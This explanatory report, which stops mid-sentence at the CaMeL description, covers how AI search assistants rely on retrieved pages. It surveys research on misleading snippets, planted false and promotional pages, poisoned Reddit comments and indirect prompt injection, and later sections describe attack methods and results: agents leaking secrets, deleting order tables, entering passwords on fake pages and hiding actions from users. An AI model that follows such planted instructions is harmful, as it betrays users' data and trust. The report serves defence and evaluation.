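In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) made the removal test more than 300 times faster by combining several shortcuts. They reused calculations shared between runs, removed whole paragraphs before testing individual sentences, and used a small model to estimate the scores of a large one from the same family. Other shortcuts can distort the result. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that its calculation assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic because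 pages found with one query tend to overlap, as the notice and the news article do.

These calculations require the probability of the original answer, which may not be available from a closed model. An operator then has several options, none fully satisfactory.

The simplest experiment is to ask the model the same question many times with the page and many times without it, and count how often each answer appears. If the model says "€400,000" in 19 of 20 runs with the page and 4 of 20 without it, the page clearly affects the answer. A difference of 12 runs to 9 could easily be chance. One run of each kind is not enough, because a model can behave differently on identical input. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) repeated runs of GPT-5.4 with identical input and found that its decision whether to cite a given page changed in 15% of cases.

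The operator can also replace the fact with a false one, as Abbas and colleagues did. This method doesn't require probabilities. The false figure should be plausible, and the operator has to substitute it everywhere the true one appears, including in titles and snippets. The operator still needs to run the test repeatedly.

Researchers can also run the removal test on an open model with the same pages. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that small models were a good guide to larger ones from the same family, but there may be no open model in a closed model's family. The open and closed models may have learned different facts, so the open model's result is weak evidence about where the closed model got the figure.

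Patel and colleagues assign credit to pages without rerunning the original model. A language model divides the answer into key points and scores how well each page supports each point, and the method calculates Shapley values from those scores. It needs much less computation because it scores each page once instead of testing combinations. They designed it to share payments fairly among publishers, and it suits that purpose. But the scores measure how well a page supports the answer, which doesn't show whether the model used the page. If the notice and the article both confirm the fine, they split the credit for that point even if the model answered from memory.

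### What this means for a reviewer

A source log, a record of the searches, pages and delivered text behind an answer, can settle some questions without an experiment. If an answer says a regulator imposed a fine of €400,000 and none of the delivered text contained that figure, the model didn't copy it from a page. If the regulator imposed the fine after the model's training ended, the model can't have remembered the figure, although it could have guessed it. But if the figure was in the delivered text and the model could also have known it from training, the log shows that the page was available but not whether the model used it.

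The number of links to a page also doesn't show whether the model used it. Selvam and Ghosh rewrote pages in two versions with the same facts, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. The model cited the structured version about 0.5 times more per answer, on average. A page can therefore gain links because of how it presents its facts. Layout alone may not explain the difference, because the two versions also differed in wording, and a test that changed only the layout gave inconsistent results.

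Testing whether a page influenced an answer requires an experiment with the original material. Selvam and Ghosh saved every message and search result, turned off live search, and changed only the part they wanted to test. An operator that runs its own search can do the same, but one that uses a developer's search tool may not have readable text to remove or edit.

The test also has to use the same model. Selvam and Ghosh warn that a closed model can change even when its recorded name and settings stay the same, and by the time the supplier complains, the developer may have withdrawn it. A test on the replacement shows only how the replacement uses the notice. An operator that runs an open model can avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

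Even with the same model and text, repeated runs show how the model tends to behave, not what happened when the employee asked. If removing the notice nearly always changes the answer, the reviewer can report that the notice was in the context and probably influenced the answer.

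## Experiments with false, biased and promotional pages

Mistakes on a web page can affect an answer that draws on it. The pages in most of these experiments mislead the model only by what they state or leave out, not by giving it instructions. Sometimes an accurate page becomes misleading when a search engine shortens it.

### What a snippet leaves out

Search engines build snippets mainly from a page's content and metadata, and fit them to the query. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (2026) explains that website owners can restrict or forbid snippets. *InfoAgent* (2025) describes the usual snippet as a shortened sentence of about 20 words. Its own search tool downloads each page and has a language model write a longer snippet.

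Suppose the regulator's notice says: "The authority proposed to fine the supplier €400,000. After hearing the company, it set the fine at €40,000." A search for the supplier's name and "fine" could return the first sentence as the snippet. The page is accurate, but a model that reads only the snippet gets the wrong figure. Snippets can also lack a date, so a model may mistake an old page for a current one.

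Snippets are still useful for deciding what to read. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), an agent used 25-token snippets to decide which sections of a document to open. Removing the snippets lowered its accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 percentage points.

The risk arises when a model reads only the search snippet. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test on recent news, every model made more searches than page visits on average. When *PaperAsk* (2025) asked models for the last sentence of a research paper's introduction, they consistently returned text from the abstract, which snippets of papers often show.

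### Answers from snippets and from full pages

Few experiments compare the two directly. In the most relevant one, *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the tested models' training ended. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but the model answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website. It had searched that site once, received 18 results and opened none of them.

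With OpenAI's own search tool, Luna opened no page in 53.6% of cases. The researchers then gave Luna and six set-ups of open models the same ten search results for each question. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. The cited page contradicted the answer in 6.4% of the snippet-only cases and 2.3% of the cases where the model had opened the page.

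Those comparisons don't prove that opening pages prevents errors, because each model chose whether to open one. Qwen3-8B, for example, skipped the pages most often and was also the least accurate. A smaller test partly avoids this problem. The researchers asked three models to check outdated claims about which club an athlete played for. In one version the model had to find the athlete's Wikipedia page among the search results, and in the other the page was already in its context.

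| Model | Accepted the outdated claim when it had to find the page | Accepted it with the page supplied |
|---|---|---|
| **gemma-4-31b** | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| **qwen3-8b** | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma opened no page in any of its 14 failures, so for that model the test comes close to comparing a snippet with a full page. Qwen sometimes failed even when it had the page. In a related experiment, Walters and colleagues tracked how strongly Qwen favoured each club at successive stages of its computation. In the failed cases, Qwen favoured the current club for a while, then switched to the old one just before answering.

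Selected passages may be a better alternative to snippets than whole pages are. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026), which presents a system for delivering such passages, gave one model the same amount of text in different forms. The model answered more accurately with selected passages than with snippets at every length tested. Selected passages also beat whole pages by 3.5 to 8.2 points, because much of a page has nothing to do with the question.

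### SafeSearch: one bad page among real results

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one search result is a page made to mislead. It used 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, misinformation and hidden instructions. Hidden instructions work differently from the other four, but the overall rates below include them.

Each case starts with a harmless question, such as which antivirus program protects best against ransomware. OpenAI's o4-mini devises a harmful outcome, for example an answer that promotes one product regardless of its quality. It also writes guidelines for a page that could cause that outcome and a checklist for recognising it in an answer. On the day of the test, GPT-4.1-mini writes the page. The researchers add the page to the end of the real Google results and compare the answers with and without it.

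They tested 17 models in up to three set-ups. In the simplest, the software sends the user's question to Google word for word and gives the model the results. With tool calling, the model decides what to search for and can search up to three times. The deep research system splits the question into parts and searches in up to three rounds. The table gives the attack success rate, which here is the share of answers that contained the intended harm.

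| Model | Simple search | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| **GPT-5** | 18.4% | 5.0% | Not tested |

Without the planted page, the average rate was 0.81%, so the page caused nearly all the harm. With it, the lowest rate in any set-up was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling. Misinformation was the hardest risk to resist. With simple search, GPT-5 repeated the false claim in 35.6% of the misinformation cases but promoted the advertised product in 13.9% of the advertising cases. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 96% and 98% of a sample of 200.

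More searching helped, at least for GPT-4.1-mini. When the model could stop early, its rate stayed at about 74% whether the limit was three, six or nine searches. When it had to use every search, the rate fell to 49.9% with three and 36.7% with nine. The bad page appeared only in the first search, so each further search added more genuine pages. Extra searches would probably help less if the same false claim appeared in later results too.

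These rates don't show how often a false page on the real web would mislead a model. The researchers kept only cases in which the planted page had already misled Qwen3-8B, which left 300 of 2,590 candidates. They also ran the tests in late 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since.

Two smaller checks by Dong and colleagues give a better idea of ordinary conditions. In the first, GPT-4.1 reviewed 8,933 Google results and classed 4.3% as probable content farms, which are sites that publish low-value articles to attract search traffic. In the second, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health, with and without search. Its answer changed in 46 cases, mostly towards accepting a risky treatment. This effect is much smaller than a 90% success rate suggests, but it occurred without any planted pages.

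### A false article at the top of the results

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, generated an entire web of 15,476 articles about made-up people, companies and events, so that models couldn't answer from training. They then placed one false article at the top of the first set of results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%.

The correct information was still available in several other articles, but the models used few of the 100 rounds of searching and reading they were allowed. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page openings per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. The models also remained highly confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though this was a small sample from one of the four invented worlds.

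Shah and Ozgur suspect that models trust the top result too much, but they tested the false article only in that position. In SafeSearch, moving the bad page from last to first raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate only from 90.5% to 94.6%. This doesn't settle whether position matters either, because a rate of 90.5% can't rise much.

Another possible reason for GPT-5's collapse is that it had learned nothing about the invented world, so it had no knowledge that could contradict the false article. Similarly, in the supplier question, a model may have learned a lot about ransomware but almost nothing about a medium-sized supplier, so little of its knowledge would contradict a false page about that supplier.

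### What makes a page convincing

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran one of the early experiments on how models choose between conflicting pages. They gave a model two paragraphs from real websites, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", for questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings with opposing paragraphs in which the model gave the answer it supported.

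The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral made little difference or lowered the win rate. Adding a line at the top that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence.

The models in that study, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now old. They also saw no web addresses, dates or publishers' names, so they had to judge the text alone. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of naming the source. They gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person, company or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured the source's effect as:

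Source preference = P(answer A with sources named) − P(answer A without sources)

For example, suppose a model gives each of two dates a 50% probability when neither has a source. If the first date's probability rises to 70% when it is attributed to a government agency and the second to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency over the user is 20 percentage points.

The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. This order is sensible for the supplier question, where the regulator's notice should outweigh a forum post. But the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, even though anyone can buy followers.

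Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is marketers' term for making pages more likely to appear in AI answers. Reviewing earlier work in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) report that authoritative language, quotations, statistics and citations can affect whether a page appears in an answer. This doesn't contradict the findings of Wan and colleagues, who measured which side the answer took. A supplier's well-written press release could get a link and a sentence in the answer even if the model follows the regulator on whether there was a fine.

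### A short comment on a popular page

Promoting a product this way doesn't require a website. In June 2026 several reports warned that a short comment on a site such as Reddit could change AI search results. One was Antipov (2026), *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?"), a Russian article based on the paper by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech. They tested the attack on three open research systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the model, rather than on ChatGPT.

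The attack works because different questions on a topic often lead to the same few pages. The researchers asked the three systems 176 questions on 11 topics, and 17–23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where users write the content. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products. Someone who adds a comment to such a page can therefore reach many users without knowing exactly what they will ask.

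For each topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that came up most often. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to that page's snippet, recommending something that doesn't exist. They didn't post anything online. In one case, they added a sentence praising an invented Mexican restaurant to the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then described the restaurant as highly recommended and cited the thread.

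| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search returned the altered page** | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| **Report named the invented product, if the page was returned** | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| **Report named the invented product, all runs** | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 is about 0.307. The 38–51% range in the paper's summary comes from the middle row, which counts only the runs in which the search found the page. Across all runs, the comment reached 22–37% of reports.

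Longer text gave only partial protection. In another test, the researchers planted about 130 words at the end of three Reddit threads per topic and gave the systems the whole threads. The systems named the invented product in 30–53% of the runs in which they received an altered thread, compared with 42–62% with three altered snippets.

The snippet test favors the attacker by assuming that the search engine will quote the planted comment. A real attacker can post a comment but can't control whether it appears in the snippet, and moderators may delete it before the search engine records it. The test may also underestimate the attack, because the researchers put the planted words at the end of the text, and a comment that many users had voted to the top might be more effective.

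The attack's success also depended on the topic. In runs where they received one altered snippet, Co-STORM and STORM recommended an invented roadside assistance service 67% and 100% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency only 30% and 0% of the time. Two topics about dietary supplements had so few recurring user-written pages that the attack rarely reached the systems. The supplier question might be similarly hard to target, unless a forum discusses the company often.

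After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit community about supplements said they were already dealing with such posts. The researchers then asked Co-STORM 460 questions about supplements, and 46 of its reports (10%) recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

Commercial products may differ a lot in how exposed they are to the attack. On the same 176 questions, 12.1% of the citations from Gemini's deep research product led to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) from OpenAI's. Citations don't show everything a system reads, so OpenAI's low figure is encouraging but doesn't prove that its product would resist the attack.

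### Lists of allowed and blocked sites

For the supplier question, an operator could allow only the websites of regulators and major newspapers. This would keep out content farms, fake reviews and most forums, but also a local newspaper that was the only one to report a fine.

Zhang and colleagues tested a block list of eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Co-STORM lost about 2 of its 12.5 pages per question and didn't search for replacements. The average quality score that an automated judge gave its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers conclude that blocking reduces quality, but the measured loss is tiny. They argue that the score is a poor measure of what users lose, such as first-hand accounts. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

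A block list misses hacked pages on ordinary sites and any open forum that isn't on the list. An allow list can let in untrusted text because it admits everything on an approved site. If an operator allows a newspaper's website, a reader's comment may come in along with the article above it, and the list can't separate them because both have the same address.

An allow list also doesn't protect against outdated pages. In the PayPal example, Luna had limited its search to the company's own website, and the wrong answer came from there.

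### Source ratings

A rating is more flexible than a list, because a model can still use a weak source when nothing better exists. Schuster and colleagues ran experiments which suggest that telling a model who published a claim can change its answer. They didn't test outside ratings, such as a score from a fact-checking organisation, so it is unclear how well models would use them.

Asking the model itself for ratings is less reliable. Schuster and colleagues also asked their 13 models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one type of source as more credible but favoured the other when it had to choose between conflicting facts. In 2024, Wan and colleagues had similarly found that models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was had little to do with which paragraph they followed.

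Ratings for whole sites have the same weakness as allow lists. A newspaper's high score doesn't measure the reliability of a reader's comment or a paid article on the same site. Rating each page separately would solve this, but pages appear and change every day, and someone would have to keep rating them.

### Agreement between pages

A model can also look for a second source, but pages that copied the same faulty article don't independently confirm its claims. If many websites copy the article, search results can include more pages with its false figure than pages with the regulator's notice.

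Schuster and colleagues tested how models handle such repetition. They attributed one version of a fact to a government agency and the other to social media users, and varied how the social media version appeared:

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift in preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Two identical tables from two users** | 33.9 points | All models favoured the users |
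| **Two identical tables from the same user** | 30.0 points | All models favoured the user |
| **One table naming both users** | 6.2 points | Models still favoured the government |

The models responded mainly to seeing the text twice. Repeating the table had a large effect even when the repeat came from the same person, while a second person's support had little effect if the table appeared only once. This was a simple multiple-choice test that didn't let the models reason before answering, so newer models that reason at length may do better.

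Shah and Ozgur found the opposite failure when they tested models on an invented web. The models often followed a false claim that usually appeared in only one article, even though several independent articles gave the truth. Agreement among sources helps only if the model looks for it, and most of the models stopped searching too early.

An operator could remove exact copies of a page before the model reads them, but this would miss reworded articles. To recognise those as one source, the software would have to trace each one back to the original report.

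### Warnings and filters

The easiest safeguard is to add a sentence to the system prompt warning the model about unreliable pages, but Dong and colleagues found this largely ineffective. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of each source and to ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the models' original preference for the government as a source.

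Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a claim appeared twice. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. An operator can retrain an open model this way, but usually not one it rents from a developer.

Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a filter to check each page before the answering model saw it. The filter caught 44.2% of the planted pages and cut the attack success rate by roughly half. GPT-4.1-mini was also among the models most easily misled, so it could recognise some bad pages when asked to look for them but still relied on such pages when answering a question. The filter mostly caught pages whose authors had made little effort to hide their purpose, and a more careful author would probably get more pages past it.

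Short comments are harder to filter. Zhang and colleagues tested programs that look for unnatural wording and found that the planted text was slightly more fluent than real users' comments. A filter that removed awkward text would therefore discard genuine comments first. Using a language model to check every retrieved page would have increased the number of model calls in their three systems by 33–61%. Checking only user-written pages would have increased it by 7–11%, but would miss false claims on other pages.

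## Experiments with hidden instructions in web pages, and with defences

A page with false information can make an assistant misreport a fine, and one that contains instructions can also make it take actions, such as opening a web address, sending a file or deleting a record.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection to two papers, by Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and by Greshake and colleagues (2023). In a direct injection the user types the instruction, whereas in an indirect one an attacker leaves it where a model will read it while doing someone else's task.

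### Why permissions matter

Suppose one of the 20 pages in the supplier case contains hostile instructions and the model follows them. The damage depends on what else the assistant can do:

| The assistant can… | A successful injection could cause… |
|---|---|
| **read public pages and answer** | a false or promotional answer |
| **also read company files** | private details in an answer that only the employee sees |
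| **also open any address or send messages** | private data reaching the attacker |
| **also pay or edit records** | a payment to the wrong account, or lost data |

The third row is what the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains that if an agent (a model that takes actions through tools) has all three, an attacker can use it to steal data with one injected instruction. An assistant that only searches and summarises has no access to private data and only limited ways to communicate with the outside world. It can still do some harm, because the employee may act on a false answer or click a link that the attacker chose.

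Some attackers disguise hostile text as an official policy that overrides earlier rules, or format it like a user's message or the model's own reasoning. Others describe the situation as a simulation, or present the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task.

### Leaking company data through a web request

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested the case in the third row of the table. The team, from the University of Augsburg and the companies Smart Labs AI and Open Hippo, built an assistant that could search a company's internal documents and retrieve web pages. The documents included a secret about an invented project. A user asked the assistant to summarise a blog post in which the researchers had hidden instructions to find the secret and send it to their server. An attack counted as successful if the secret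 reached the server.

In one experiment, researchers wrote 89 hostile texts, put each into 12 forms and tried all 1,068 versions once on every model. The attacks succeeded 72.4% of the time against xAI's Grok 4, 28.3% against a large Qwen3 model, 6.0% against Claude 3 Haiku, and 0.0% against GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4. Larger models were not clearly safer. Disguising the text with codes or unusual characters generally made it less effective, because the models were less able to follow it.

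These rates are per attempt. The researchers fixed the attack texts in advance, and some of the most effective had been public since 2023. A rate of 0% therefore means only that a model resisted a fixed list of attacks, which is easier than resisting an adaptive attacker who studies each failure and tries again. But the test also favoured the attacker in some ways, because the researchers sent the assistant straight to the hostile page and added no defences beyond the model's own training.

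The paper calls the leaking tool "web search", but the tool could retrieve a page from any address. The difference matters to operators because a page request goes to whoever owns the address, who may be the attacker, while a search query goes to the search provider. If a hostile page caused the model to put private words in a query, Bing or Google would see them, but the attacker normally would not. Anthropic's fetch tool should block this particular attack, because it opens only addresses already in the conversation.

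### MUZZLE: an attacker that learns from failure

*MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues at Northeastern University and Mozilla, automates the persistent attacker that the Augsburg test lacked. It attacks web agents, which control a browser by clicking, typing and moving between sites. The agents ran in a closed imitation of the web with a site for managing software projects, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool.

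MUZZLE first monitors the agent during a harmless task, such as asking about an item for sale, and identifies which parts of each page the agent pays attention to. It then writes a hostile text and places it where an ordinary user could post, for example in a reply to a listing. If the attack fails, MUZZLE checks whether the agent saw the text, then rewrites it if so and moves it if not.

The paper reports 44 successful attacks, and its results add up to 100 runs, so the attacker fully achieved its aim in 44% of runs. This rate is per run, not per attempt or per scenario, because MUZZLE could make many attempts within a run and the researchers ran each scenario five times.

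Some attacks went well beyond the site where they started. In two of five runs, an agent browsing the marketplace followed instructions in a listing reply, signed in to the separate database tool with stored credentials and deleted a table of orders. In four of five runs on the forum, an agent typed the user's password into a fake page that MUZZLE presented as a verification step, although the same model often hesitated when told outright to hand over credentials.

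The models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and an open Qwen model, are now old. GPT-4o often began to follow the attacker's instructions and then returned to the user's task. It deleted the user's forum account in one of five runs, while GPT-4.1 did so in four.

Syros and colleagues checked every success by hand, which more studies should do. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored recorded runs from another test in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when the agent only had to use the tool the attacker wanted, and 1.2% when it also had to use the attacker's details, such as the right recipient for an email. The audit also found that 91% of the hostile texts never reached the agent but the test still counted them as attempts, which could make an agent look safer than it was.

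### Public contests

Companies also pay people to attack their models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that Gray Swan, a security company, ran in spring 2025, with both direct and indirect attacks on 22 models. Dziemian and colleagues report on a later contest limited to indirect attacks, in which 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios involving software tools, coding and graphical interfaces. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer.

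The attacks were adaptive, since participants saw each response and could try again. Participants made about 271,600 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The success rates are much higher when counted by scenario. Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 main scenarios (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A company choosing a model could see 0.5% in one report and 35% in another without realising that both describe Opus 4.5 in the same contest. The 0.5% figure is a better guide to the risk from a single hostile page, and the 35% figure to the risk from an attacker willing to spend weeks on one target.

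Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker may not need to know which model will read the page.

Attackers in the contest had the advantage of reading the conversation up to that point and knowing exactly which action they had to cause, but they had only one turn in which to succeed. Most models ran with their reasoning turned off, which may have affected the results. When the researchers reran a set of successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

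### What developers report

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Much of the detail below comes from press reports on those cards. VentureBeat covered the card for Claude Opus 4.8, and The Decoder covered the one for Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August 2026 update from OpenAI. An earlier VentureBeat article gives figures for Opus 4.6.

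| Model | Setting | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Computer use | Success on the first attempt | 17.8% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Computer use | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | Browser | Each attempt | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Gray Swan's benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
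| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | Emails, web pages, files and tools | Each attempt | 3.77% |

OpenAI's attacker was GPT-Red, a model it trained by rewarding it for finding successful attacks. This is a harder test than the one in the GPT-5.5 card, which VentureBeat says used known attacks on a single kind of tool. Readers still can't use the results to rank OpenAI and Anthropic, because each company chose its own scenarios and attackers.

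*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind also runs adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacking program doesn't have access to the user's conversation, so a hostile text has to work across many conversations. This is closer to an attack from a real web page, whose owner can't see the user's conversation either.

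The absence of successful attacks on Opus 5 is impressive, but 129 scenarios can't prove immunity. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes in about one of every 20 such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

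Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model became more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves. A user who copies a web page into the chat therefore loses some of the protection that applies when the assistant fetches the page.

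The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness on that benchmark was in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

### One hundred hostile pages

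A low rate per attempt can add up. Suppose each hostile page has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the outcomes are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the odds of the next. The model resists a single page with probability 0.99 and all 100 pages with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

| Success rate per hostile page | 10 hostile pages | 100 hostile pages | 1,000 hostile pages |
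|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| **1%** | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| **5%** | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation counts only hostile pages, and most pages aren't hostile. If one page in 10,000 were, an assistant would have to read about a million pages to encounter 100 hostile ones. One employee's assistant would never read that many, but a large company whose staff ask 50,000 questions a day, with 20 pages read for each, would reach a million in a day.

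The assumption that attempts are independent does not hold for Opus 4.6. If each attempt had succeeded independently 17.8% of the time, the attacker's success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but it took 200 attempts to reach that rate. Some scenarios were probably easy to break and others resisted almost every attempt, so repeated attempts on the hard ones added little.

The same can happen across a company's assistants. Suppose half of them never fail, and the other half fail on 2% of hostile pages. The average failure rate is still 1%, but the chance that an assistant picked at random fails at least once in 100 hostile pages is 43%. In the extreme case, where one assistant in 100 fails on every hostile page and the rest never fail, that chance is 1%.

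If an attacker puts the same text on 100 pages, the copies will also tend to succeed or fail together. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked again.

Attackers who learn from failures can raise their success rate over time. In the contest, the number of successes kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports 460 trials on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, in which the position of the hostile text in the series of tool results affected success more than its style did. The same page can therefore carry a different risk depending on whether the model opens it first or fifth.

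So 63% is a useful warning about small percentages, but it isn't a forecast for any particular company.

### Training, detectors and labels

Three kinds of defence try to stop the model from following the instruction in the first place.

The most basic defence is training. Google DeepMind used a program to generate realistic attacks, then trained Gemini on examples in which the correct response ignores the embedded instruction and completes the user's request. IT Brief New Zealand reports that this had no substantial effect on performance in standard tasks. SecurityWeek gives results for one adaptive attack, in which a program drafts hostile texts, tests them, discards the failures and refines the rest. In an email task, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. That is a large improvement, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time,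 and other differences between the two versions may account for some of the drop.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports on research in which training agents on more examples of attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of examples may contain the same attack many times, which would teach a model little about new ones.

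A detector is a separate check for hostile instructions in what the model reads. It has to examine web pages and other tool results, as well as what users type. Many companies screen only user input, and Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* explains that this misses indirect injection, because the user didn't write the hostile text. Google runs detectors on content that Gemini processes, and Anthropic uses "probes" for the same purpose.

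Anthropic's safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt. For Opus 4.6, where the attacker had 200 attempts, the safeguards reduced the rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The models and settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a safeguard can stop most single attempts and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

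Detectors also take time and raise false alarms. An article about prompt injection may quote an attack, and a strict detector would remove that article even when a security team was looking for it. Checking less text takes less time. In Rashidi's trials, cleaning only the first tool result would have covered 67% of the successful attacks, but an attacker who knew this would aim for the second result.

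The third approach marks untrusted text, for example with a clear boundary around each web page and a reminder that anything inside is information only. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) traces both ideas to BIPIA, an early benchmark for these attacks, and Google adds similar reminders for Gemini. Marking uses almost no extra resources and doesn't remove any content. Its weakness is that a passage's style often influences a model more than its tag does, as Ye and colleagues found. When the researchers tried texts from the contest on other models, those that imitated the format of genuine instructions or messages were among the most successful.

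Many defences that did well in their developers' own tests have failed against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. According to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article, the study tested 12 defences in all and the human attackers got past them every time. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have beaten some defences whose originally reported attack success rate was 0%. These results give operators reason to ask a vendor who attacked the product in testing, and whether those attackers could adapt to its defences.

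### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

Other defences assume that some injections will succeed and try to limit the consequences.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" turns Willison's warning into a limit on what an agent may do without human approval. The agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted content, it can reach sensitive data or systems, and it can communicate externally or make external changes. An operator could apply the rule to the supplier assistant by giving it web access in one session and company files in another. A more flexible version would let the assistant read the files first, but once it opened a web page, the software would remove its ability to send messages or open newly composed web addresses.

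This protection works even if the model doesn't detect an attack, because the software has no way to send a message. But it also blocks useful work, such as comparing the regulator's notice with the company's contract and emailing the result to a colleague. SC Media reports that companies have abandoned trials of agents whose restrictions made them ineffective.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tries to keep more of the usefulness by separating planning from reading. If the employee asks the assistant to look up the fine and add it to the supplier's file, the work goes roughly like this:

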